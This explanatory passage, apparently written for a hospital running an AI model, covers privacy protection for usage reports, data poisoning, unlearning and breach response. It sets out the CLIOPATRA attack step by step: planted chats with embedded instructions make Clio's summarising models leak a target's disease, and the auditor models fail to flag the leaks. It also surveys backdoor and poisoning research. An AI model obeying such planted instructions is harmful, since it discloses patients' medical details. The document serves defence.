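A minimum group size prevents a report from giving separate figures for very small groups of patients, but readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count from the published ones. Suppose a hospital network suppresses any count below ten and reports how many patients asked about HIV tests at each of its ten hospitals. If the published total is 131 and the nine visible counts add up to 128, the missing count is three. To prevent this subtraction, the network can suppress a second count or leave out the total.

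Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) acknowledges the same problem with percentages. If 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

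The minimum should apply to people as well as chats, because one patient with a chronic illness may account for 30 chats. Even a large group offers little protection if everyone in it shares the same sensitive detail. If a report shows that all 12 patients from one village who used the assistant in May asked about addiction treatment, anyone who knows that a neighbour was among them learns what the neighbour asked about.

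No single minimum suits every report. Mehta suggests a higher one for sensitive subjects such as mental health. A higher minimum removes more of the rare topics, which may be the ones other hospitals most want to know about.

### Planting chats to expose one patient

The protection from a minimum group size also depends on the other members of the group being genuine. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can fill a group with planted chats so that it includes only one real person.

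They attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. Their targets were 100 invented medical chats, each of which mentioned a patient's age, sex, symptoms and previous disease. The attacker knew the age, the sex and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. The attack has four steps:

1. Write a chat that resembles the target's, using the known details, so that the software will put both in the same cluster.
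2. Add instructions that make the first model preserve the planted text and the summarising model include any medical history in the cluster.
3. Submit one copy fewer than the minimum cluster size, which is 49 copies if the minimum is 50.
4. Search the published summaries for the known details and read the disease from the one that matches.

If a system publishes summaries only for clusters of at least 50 chats, an attacker can plant 49 and see whether a summary appears. It will appear only if another chat, such as the target's, joins the cluster. The minimum size therefore helps the attacker learn that the cluster contains somebody else's chat.

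The attack can work only if the first model's description of the target chat names the disease. That model had instructions to leave out identifying information, but its descriptions still named the disease in 39% to 73% of the target chats, depending on which model was used.

The researchers mixed the targets with 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and ran Clio with four families of models. When no summary matched, the attacker used a guess that a language model made from the known details. Guessing alone was right for 22% of the targets. All figures in the table are percentages of the targets.

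| | Qwen | Gemma | LLaMA | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with guessing alone | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Correct when software searched the summaries | 71 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Correct when a language model read the summaries | 81 | 44 | 42 | 39 |
| Answered from a summary, with no guesses | 65 | 19 | 20 | 17 |

The figures without guesses are the clearest measure of what the summaries disclosed. With Claude models, the attacker found a disease for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. With Qwen, the attacker found one for 65 and was wrong once. The 34% success rate for Claude understates the danger of an attacker who can tell real disclosures from guesses.

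A summary that mentions an age, a sex and a disease can reveal the disease to an attacker who already knows who the target is, even though it names no one. In another test, the attack recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 chats about programming. Those chats included an explicit request to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made it more likely to survive the first step.

### More chats, fewer successful attacks

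The attack becomes harder as the collection grows, because the planted chats are less likely to end up in the target's cluster. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five of the target's symptoms confidently extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, and every extracted disease was correct.

At 100,000 chats, however, the 2% rate reflects success on only two targets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The researchers didn't test collections as large as the 250,000 conversations in Anthropic's recent studies.

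The hospital has more reason to worry about the results for small collections. If patients have a few thousand chats with its assistant each month, its reports would be closer to the tests in which the attack worked best.

### Checks that missed the leak

Annamalai and colleagues gave 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease to the model that checks summaries in Clio's final step. The model rates privacy from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 should remove the cluster. It flagged none of the 163 and gave more than half of them the top rating. A more powerful auditing model also flagged none. The explanations for the high ratings mentioned that there were no names, that age and sex are common information and that the symptoms were generic. The auditor had treated each detail as harmless on its own, although together the details pointed to one patient.

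Software that removes duplicates might catch 49 identical chats, and a person might notice a strange summary. To make the attack stealthier, the researchers varied the wording of the planted chats and made the summary look like a routine request that happened to mention a disease. The share of summaries that contained the target's age, sex or symptoms fell from 100% to at most 15%, depending on the model.

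With Claude models, this version still extracted the disease for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the original. With Gemma, the rate fell from 37% to 13%. With LLaMA, it rose from 23% to 44%, which the researchers attribute to more powerful instructions in the planted chats. They didn't test whether human reviewers or duplicate filters would have caught the attack.

Their algorithm also applied the minimum only to the number of chats, while Clio is designed to check the number of accounts too. The hospital could make this check much stricter than a public chatbot can. If it accepts chats only from registered patients and counts each patient once per cluster, an attacker would need to control 49 patients' accounts to fill a group of 50.

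### The dispute over Anthropic's audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the overall risk and commented on how feasible the attack would be. The company said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to the system.

In a later appendix, Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult for the likely reward. The company publishes the dates of the sampled conversations only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them. Enough planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a cluster and get past automated and human review. In the recent studies, Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it.

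Anthropic also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

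Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit doesn't adequately rule out their attack. Giving outside researchers access and publishing the summaries create new reasons to plant chats, and someone close to a study might know its design. They argue that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how impractical it is to insert enough conversations, potentially millions. They cite an Anthropic threat report as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate on that scale. One of the three, Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop Urania, an alternative to Clio.

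The objection to the audit is sound. The specialists worked from finished clusters, so they could not plant chats. Their failure to identify anyone is useful evidence that readers of the published data would also struggle to do so, but the audit did not test attackers who plant chats before the clusters are made.

Anthropic's argument about sampling is also strong when the attacker wants a particular person's secret. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 100. The attacker would need to plant about 4,900 chats to expect 49 in the sample, and the target's own chat would have only a 1% chance of being selected. If the attack then worked for 2% of the selected targets, its overall chance of success would be about 1 in 5,000. A hospital that summarises every chat on a fixed monthly schedule wouldn't have this protection.

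### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy can protect published counts as well as training data. The usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors much less likely than small ones. The probability density of an error x is:

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b)

Here b is the scale of the noise, which equals the average size of the error. If one person can change the count by at most 1, setting b = 1/ε gives a privacy budget of ε. A count with ε = 0.5 therefore needs b = 2, and 95% of the errors are smaller than 6.

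Noise that changes a count by 6 hardly matters if 400 patients asked about visiting hours. But if three patients asked about a rare disease, the published count could easily be 0 or 8, which makes it almost useless to readers. The noise protects these patients by hiding whether they are in the data.

Before it chooses how much noise to add, the hospital has to decide how much one person can contribute. If it counts chats and accepts up to five from each patient, one patient can change the count by up to 5, and the noise scale must rise from 2 to 10. A table of topics uses the privacy budget only once if each patient appears under a single topic. If patients can appear under several, the limit of five has to apply to the table as a whole.

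The hospital should also compare the noisy count, not the true one, with its minimum group size. In the attack on Clio, a cluster of 49 planted chats appeared only when a real chat joined it. With a noisy count at ε = 0.5, one extra chat can change the probability of publication by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

### A year of releases

Each new release reveals a little more, so the hospital needs to calculate the total privacy loss. The simplest way is to add the ε values. Suppose the hospital publishes a daily count of the patients who used the assistant, with ε = 0.01 for each count. A patient who uses it every day affects all 365 counts in a year, so the total is 365 × 0.01 = 3.65.

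Advanced composition is a theorem that often gives a lower total in exchange for a small allowance δ. For k releases, the total is:

ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With k = 365, ε = 0.01 and δ of one in a million, the first part is about 1.004 and the second about 0.037, for a total of 1.04. A total of 3.65 lets one patient's data change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 38, while a total of 1.04 limits that factor to about 2.8, apart from the allowance δ.

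The daily figures are inaccurate under either calculation. At ε = 0.01, the noise has a scale of 100, so about 5% of the published counts would be off by 300 or more. The hospital would do better to publish less often. The table compares daily figures with monthly ones that count each patient once per month.

| Releases per year | ε per release | Scale of the noise | Total by addition | Total by advanced composition |
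|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.65 | 1.04 |
| 12 | 0.304 | 3.3 | 3.65 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 0.087 | 11.5 | 1.04 | 1.7 |

For the monthly releases, addition gives a lower total than advanced composition. Both totals are valid upper limits, so the hospital can use the lower one. Monthly figures with a total of 1.04 need noise of scale 11.5, about a ninth of the scale for the daily figures.

The privacy loss also depends on whether the protected unit is a chat or a patient. Each chat affects only one daily count, so its loss stays at 0.01 all year, while the loss for a patient with 365 chats could reach 3.65. The hospital should state which unit it protects.

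The publisher should also save each noisy figure and reuse it. If each request for the same count got new noise, a reader could average the answers and remove most of the noise.

### Private summaries and what they lose

Noise is easy to add to a number but not to a sentence. In Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, the solution is to publish sentences that depend only on noisy numbers:

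1. Convert the chats into embeddings and use a differentially private method to find the centres of the clusters.
2. Assign each chat to the nearest centre and add noise to the size of each cluster. Skip any cluster whose noisy size is too small.
3. For a sample of chats in each cluster, have a model choose up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200.
4. Add noise to the keyword counts and keep the most common keywords.
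5. Give only those keywords to a model, which writes the summary.

The model that writes the summary never receives any chats, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal one. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a model following instructions to omit private details.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared its summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio, and measured what share of the topics remained. The total budget in the table is the sum of the budgets for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and creating the keyword list.

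| Total ε | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. Even the strictest setting allows a factor of e^5, or about 148, which is a weak guarantee for medical chats. The researchers couldn't determine which topics disappeared. They suspect that the clustering excluded some types of conversation altogether.

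When a language model compared individual summaries, it preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when it scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so it was choosing between poor summaries. The loss of topics matters more for a hospital that wants to learn about unusual problems.

Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on a simplified version of Urania. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attacker extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer tell which disclosures were real. At ε = 50, between 58% and 100% of the extracted diseases were correct. Privacy budgets this large guarantee almost nothing, so the improvement at ε = 25 might not hold against a different attack.

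#### Why Google could use a much smaller budget

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied how people generate and edit images with Gemini. They analysed 2.1 million conversations with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. They still published about 800 clusters, but the noise made some comparisons of the language in people's requests too imprecise to rely on.

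A large collection helps because the noise in a count doesn't grow with the count. Random sampling also lowers the privacy budget, since any given conversation is probably not in the sample. For example, if each conversation has a 1% chance of selection, a method with ε = 2 has an effective ε of about 0.06. Google can discard most of its conversations and still have millions, but a hospital that sampled 1% of 10,000 chats would have only 100.

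Like the original version of Urania, Google's study protects each conversation separately. Someone with 25 conversations in the data could have a total privacy loss of up to 1. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

#### Choosing the questions first

The hospital may not need free-text summaries. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHIP* that cluster summaries are often too coarse to answer detailed questions, such as which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. Their method starts with the analyst's questions and uses a model to sort each chat into categories that help answer them. It then publishes a table of invented records whose totals roughly match those of the real records, with noise added to protect individual chats.

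On WildChat, this raised accuracy on questions with definite answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points over the best earlier private method. It did less well on some questions, such as those about long conversations that kept changing subject.

With only a few thousand chats a month, the hospital could use a simpler version. It could choose about ten topics in advance, count how many patients asked about each, and add noise to the counts. This would miss any topic not on the list, but a planted chat could at most add one to a count.

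### Poisoning a model to make it leak

An attacker can also poison training data to make a model reveal more about other people's records, as *Truth Serum* (Tramèr et al., 2022) shows. The hospital's monthly retraining could be vulnerable to this, because ratings from an attacker and answers that contain a patient's details may enter the same training run.

A privacy test on a model trained only on honest data may therefore underestimate the leak. When the hospital tests a copy of its assistant with fictional patients, it should repeat the test with planted examples designed to expose those patients. The cap on ratings per account would limit how many such examples one attacker could add.

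## Responding when poisoned data or a leak is discovered

The hospital's filters, tests and limits will miss some attacks, so it also needs a plan for when one succeeds. The hospital can replace a poisoned model if it has kept the right records. The response to a leak mostly limits what people can learn next, because the hospital can't take back a secret they have already read.

### Stopping the harm without destroying the evidence

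Suppose a pharmacist notices in September that the assistant recommends too high a dose of one drug. The hospital could respond in this order:

1. Turn off answers about doses and send those questions to a pharmacist.
2. Copy the model, training data, retrieval store and logs before changing any of them.
3. Ask the question again with retrieval turned off, to see whether the fault comes from a document or from the model.
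4. If it comes from the model, look for the training examples responsible and list every version that learned from them.
5. Return to a version that predates the first of those examples.
6. Remove the poisoned examples and rebuild the model from the rest.
7. Test the new model with the question that exposed the fault, variants of it and the usual fixed questions, then release it gradually.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. But if a model is recommending a dangerous dose to patients, their questions should be redirected immediately, which leaves the evidence intact. Deleting suspicious examples or overwriting the model would destroy evidence, so those steps should wait until the copies are made.

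The logs should contain the assistant's exact answers, because a model may answer the same question differently later. CoSAI also recommends recording the model version and the retrieved documents, and tracking which user inputs enter the training data. With these records, the hospital could find and contact every patient who received advice about the drug from a faulty version.

### Why last month's version may not be safe

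The monthly retraining uses ratings from two months earlier. Suppose an attacker began submitting dishonest ratings in April, and each new version learned from all the ratings so far. The hospital asks every saved version 100 questions about the drug:

| Version | Newest ratings used | Dishonest ratings used so far | Wrong doses in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | March | 0 | 0 |
| June | April | 20 | 0 |
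| July | May | 40 | 8 |
| August | June | 60 | 35 |
| September | July | 80 | 60 |

Reverting to the August version would bring back much of the fault. The June version passes the test, but it had already been trained on 20 dishonest ratings, which may affect its answers to questions the test didn't include. Only the May version predates the attack, and the test can't distinguish it from the June version.

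The hospital therefore needs a record for each version, with the hash of the model file, the version it started from and the exact data used. It can then find the earliest rating from any of the attacker's accounts and choose a version from before that date. If investigators later find that the attacker had another account active in February, the May version is not safe either. If the open-weight model was already poisoned when the hospital downloaded it, every version contains the poison and the hospital needs a different model.

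An older version may also give outdated advice. If guidelines changed the dose of another drug in July, the May version could still recommend the old one, so pharmacists should approve its answers about doses until the new model is ready. Restoring the model doesn't clean the retrieval store or the assistant's saved notes, so the hospital has to check those separately.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training examples

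Data attribution methods try to find the training examples that most influenced an answer. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, describes them as taking the training examples, the model and one or more answers of interest, and scoring each example for its relevance to those answers.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, approach the problem in reverse, by asking how learning the answer would affect the model's fit to its training data:

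1. Take the bad answer.
2. Adjust the model slightly to make the answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely.
3. Measure how much each adjustment changes the model's error on every training example.
4. Rank the examples by the size of the change.

They report better results than earlier methods but still call attribution a fundamental open problem. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), existing methods scale poorly to the number of parameters in modern language models. *DebugLM* (2026) says attribution scores also become unstable when a model goes through several stages of training, as the hospital's assistant does. The paper proposes training the model to report the source of what it has learned, which wouldn't help with a model already in use.

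The accuracy figures are modest. In one test, poisoned instructions made a model more negative about Joe Biden, and *f-INE* (2025) placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for an earlier method and an expected 20% for a random order.

If the hospital had 250 poisoned samples among its 50,000 examples and found the same 60% of them, its staff would have to review 10,000 examples to find 150. At two minutes each, this would take over 330 hours. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results predicts that the remaining 100 would work about as well as the original 250. The ranking is more useful for finding leads. If several of the highest-ranked examples came from one contractor or website, staff can use the provenance records to find everything else from that source.

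Planted documents are easier to trace, because a log of retrieved passages narrows the search to a few. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports a method that detected over 90% of poisoning for nearly all the models tested. Keeping false alarms below 10% required different settings, and a compromise between the two settings detected over 80%.

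In federated learning, the server can trace an attack to devices but not to individual training examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes a server that saves the shared model and the devices' updates at certain points during training. When someone finds a misclassified input, the server uses these records to look for the devices responsible.

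### Full retraining and sharded retraining

Full retraining is the simplest repair. The hospital removes the 250 poisoned samples, goes back to the model it originally downloaded and fine-tunes it on the other 49,750, so the new model has learned nothing from the removed samples. Retraining could be too expensive for a developer who has to repeat months of pretraining.

Sharded retraining reduces the work by using a separate model for each shard, as partition-and-vote training does. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, developed it for people who ask a company to delete their data. Within each shard, it works like this:

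1. Add the data in slices and save the model before each new slice.
2. To delete an example, return to the model saved before the slice that contains it, and train again from there without it.

If the hospital splits its 50,000 examples into 20 equal shards, one poisoned example means it retrains on only the 2,500 in that shard. Slices can reduce this further. If each shard has five slices of 500 examples and the poison is in the fourth, the hospital repeats only the last two training steps. Those steps use 2,000 and 2,500 examples, out of 7,500 across all five, so they take about 60% of the shard's original training work.

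The saving disappears when the poison is spread out. If k poisoned samples fall into the 20 shards at random, the average number of affected shards is:

20 × (1 − 0.95^k)

| Poisoned samples | Shards to retrain, on average | Examples to train on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 4.5 | About 11,300 |
| 25 | 14.5 | About 36,100 |
| 250 | 20 | Nearly 50,000 |

When 250 samples are scattered across the shards, the chance that at least one shard contains none of them is less than 1 in 10,000. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly found that sharding stops saving time once the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards.

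They also found that a company that can predict which data it will have to delete can save work by grouping that data. The hospital could put all of one contributor's examples in the same shard. If that contributor turned out to have written all 250 poisoned samples, only one shard would need retraining, and the poison would have influenced only one vote in 20. However, a model trained on a few people's examples may perform poorly on subjects they never wrote about.

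Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards with 50 slices each, which made retraining 4.6 times faster on shopping records and 2.5 times faster on images of house numbers, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image task, retraining was only 1.4 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss of accuracy on complex tasks to about two points. The hospital also starts from such a model, but the method, like partition-and-vote training, suits a small classifier better than an assistant.

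### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from chosen data. Methods differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. Start with the poisoned model and a list of the samples to forget.
2. Reverse the usual training step on those samples, which makes the model fit them less well.
3. Train on some of the clean data to repair any damage.
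4. Stop while the work is still much less than full retraining would take.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the original training computation. They tested the methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. No method consistently matched full retraining.

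Some repairs came close to matching full retraining. In an attack on general accuracy, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on only the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. But this method usually failed against targeted attacks, which affect chosen images. Reversing the training steps helped against targeted attacks on the image model but not on GPT-2. In the test of general accuracy, it left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

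Researchers have proposed two reasons why the effect of poisoned samples is hard to undo, but have tested them only on simple models. Poisoned samples move the model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary samples, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also seem to move the parameters in a direction that training on clean data barely affects.

Most of the eight methods looked successful on a standard membership inference test. The researchers had also added faint random noise to some training samples, and a more sensitive test checked whether the model still responded to that noise. It found traces that the standard test had missed. This matters when a patient asks the hospital to delete a record, because a model can pass a membership test and still retain something from the record.

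#### Newer results

Investigators rarely find all the poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods perform much worse when investigators have identified less than 80% of it. Full retraining has the same weakness, since the new model can learn the same behaviour from any poison left in the data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method designed for this situation. The method removed poison more successfully than SSD, one of the eight methods above, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

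*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on CIFAR-10 with the poisoned data already identified, and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method handled 2,500 wrong labels but damaged the model's accuracy when used to unlearn 5,000.

The most favourable result comes from *BackFlush* (2026), which reports that planting an extra backdoor and then removing it also eliminates older ones. The attack success rate fell to about 1%, with about 99% accuracy on clean inputs. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to ignore one trigger suppressed some other backdoors, but not those that made the model output a fixed sentence.

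These results make unlearning a reasonable temporary repair for a developer who can't retrain soon. The hospital has less to gain from it:

| Repair | Training work for 250 scattered samples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 49,750 examples | Any poison still in the data |
| Sharded retraining | 49,750 examples, across all 20 shards | The same, and the hospital must have set up the shards beforehand |
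| Approximate unlearning | Up to the equivalent of 5,000 examples, at 10% of the original work | The behaviour may survive even with a complete list |

Unlearning would save the hospital at most one fairly small training run, and the hospital would then have to spend time checking whether the model had unlearned the dangerous dose.

#### Deletion requests from an attacker

Attackers can also exploit the deletion process. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), the attacker plants poisoned images along with camouflage images that keep the backdoor dormant. When the attacker asks for the camouflage to be deleted, the backdoor becomes active. The attack worked with several unlearning methods on two image datasets. Full retraining may be no safer, because it would remove the camouflage and keep the poison. The hospital should therefore test its model after every deletion, as it does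 after the monthly retraining.

*Hard to Forget* (2021) demonstrated another attack, in which users submit data designed to slow down some unlearning methods, then ask for its removal.

### Responding to a leak

Suppose the hospital planned to publish monthly counts with a noise scale of 11.5, for a total privacy budget of 1.04 over the year. After six reports, an engineer discovers that the software has been using a scale of 3.3. The hospital should take these steps:

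1. Stop all further releases from the same patients' data, including reports that seem unrelated.
2. List everything already published and keep exact copies.
3. Estimate what someone could now infer.
4. Notify the authorities and the people affected, where required.
5. Retire whatever remains of the privacy budget.

Taking the reports off the website is sensible, but the estimate should still assume that someone has all six and everything else the hospital has published. Staff can then try to reconstruct individual records, as the Census Bureau researchers did with the 2010 census, and check which patients someone could identify by matching those records with other public information.

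In this case, no privacy budget remains to retire. With a scale of 3.3, each report used about 0.30 instead of 0.087, so the six together used about 1.8, well over the year's limit. Adding more noise to later reports can't reduce that loss, and publishing corrected versions of the six would add to it, because each correction is another release about the same patients. If the software had added no noise at all, the privacy loss would have no finite bound.

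Even if the error had used only part of the budget, the hospital should not use the rest until it understood what had leaked. A new budget in January wouldn't erase the old loss, since a patient in both years' reports is exposed to both.

A leak through the assistant's answers is easier to trace. The hospital can search its logs for every answer that revealed the information, identify the accounts that received it and ask those users to delete their copies. If the information came from a training example, the hospital should remove the example and retrain the model. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version was trained without the example.

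### Notification in the European Union and the United States

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to its data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk to people is likely to be high, Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell them without undue delay. The hospital can report to the authority in stages, so it doesn't have to finish its estimate first. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed longer deadlines and fewer reports to authorities, so the hospital should check which rules are in force.

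In the United States, the breach notification rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires most hospitals to notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering a breach of unsecured health information. If the breach affects 500 or more people, they must also notify the Department of Health and Human Services within the same period. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, they must notify the media as well.

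Other duties may apply at the same time. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have their own notification laws and that separate EU rules cover critical infrastructure and financial institutions. It recommends consulting a lawyer.

It isn't always clear whether an incident counts as a breach. The GDPR's definition requires a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A planted dose that involves no real patient may fall outside this definition, although CoSAI's broader one includes attacks on a model's integrity even when their effect is indirect. Lawyers could also disagree about a table that the hospital published deliberately but that revealed sensitive information only when combined with another.

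CISA has published a playbook for voluntary sharing of information about AI incidents, and NIST plans to update its guidance on responding to attacks on AI. Before the hospital shares technical details with other organisations or issues a public notice, it should remove anything that would help others repeat the inference. A notice that names the two tables to subtract would expose the same patients to many more people.
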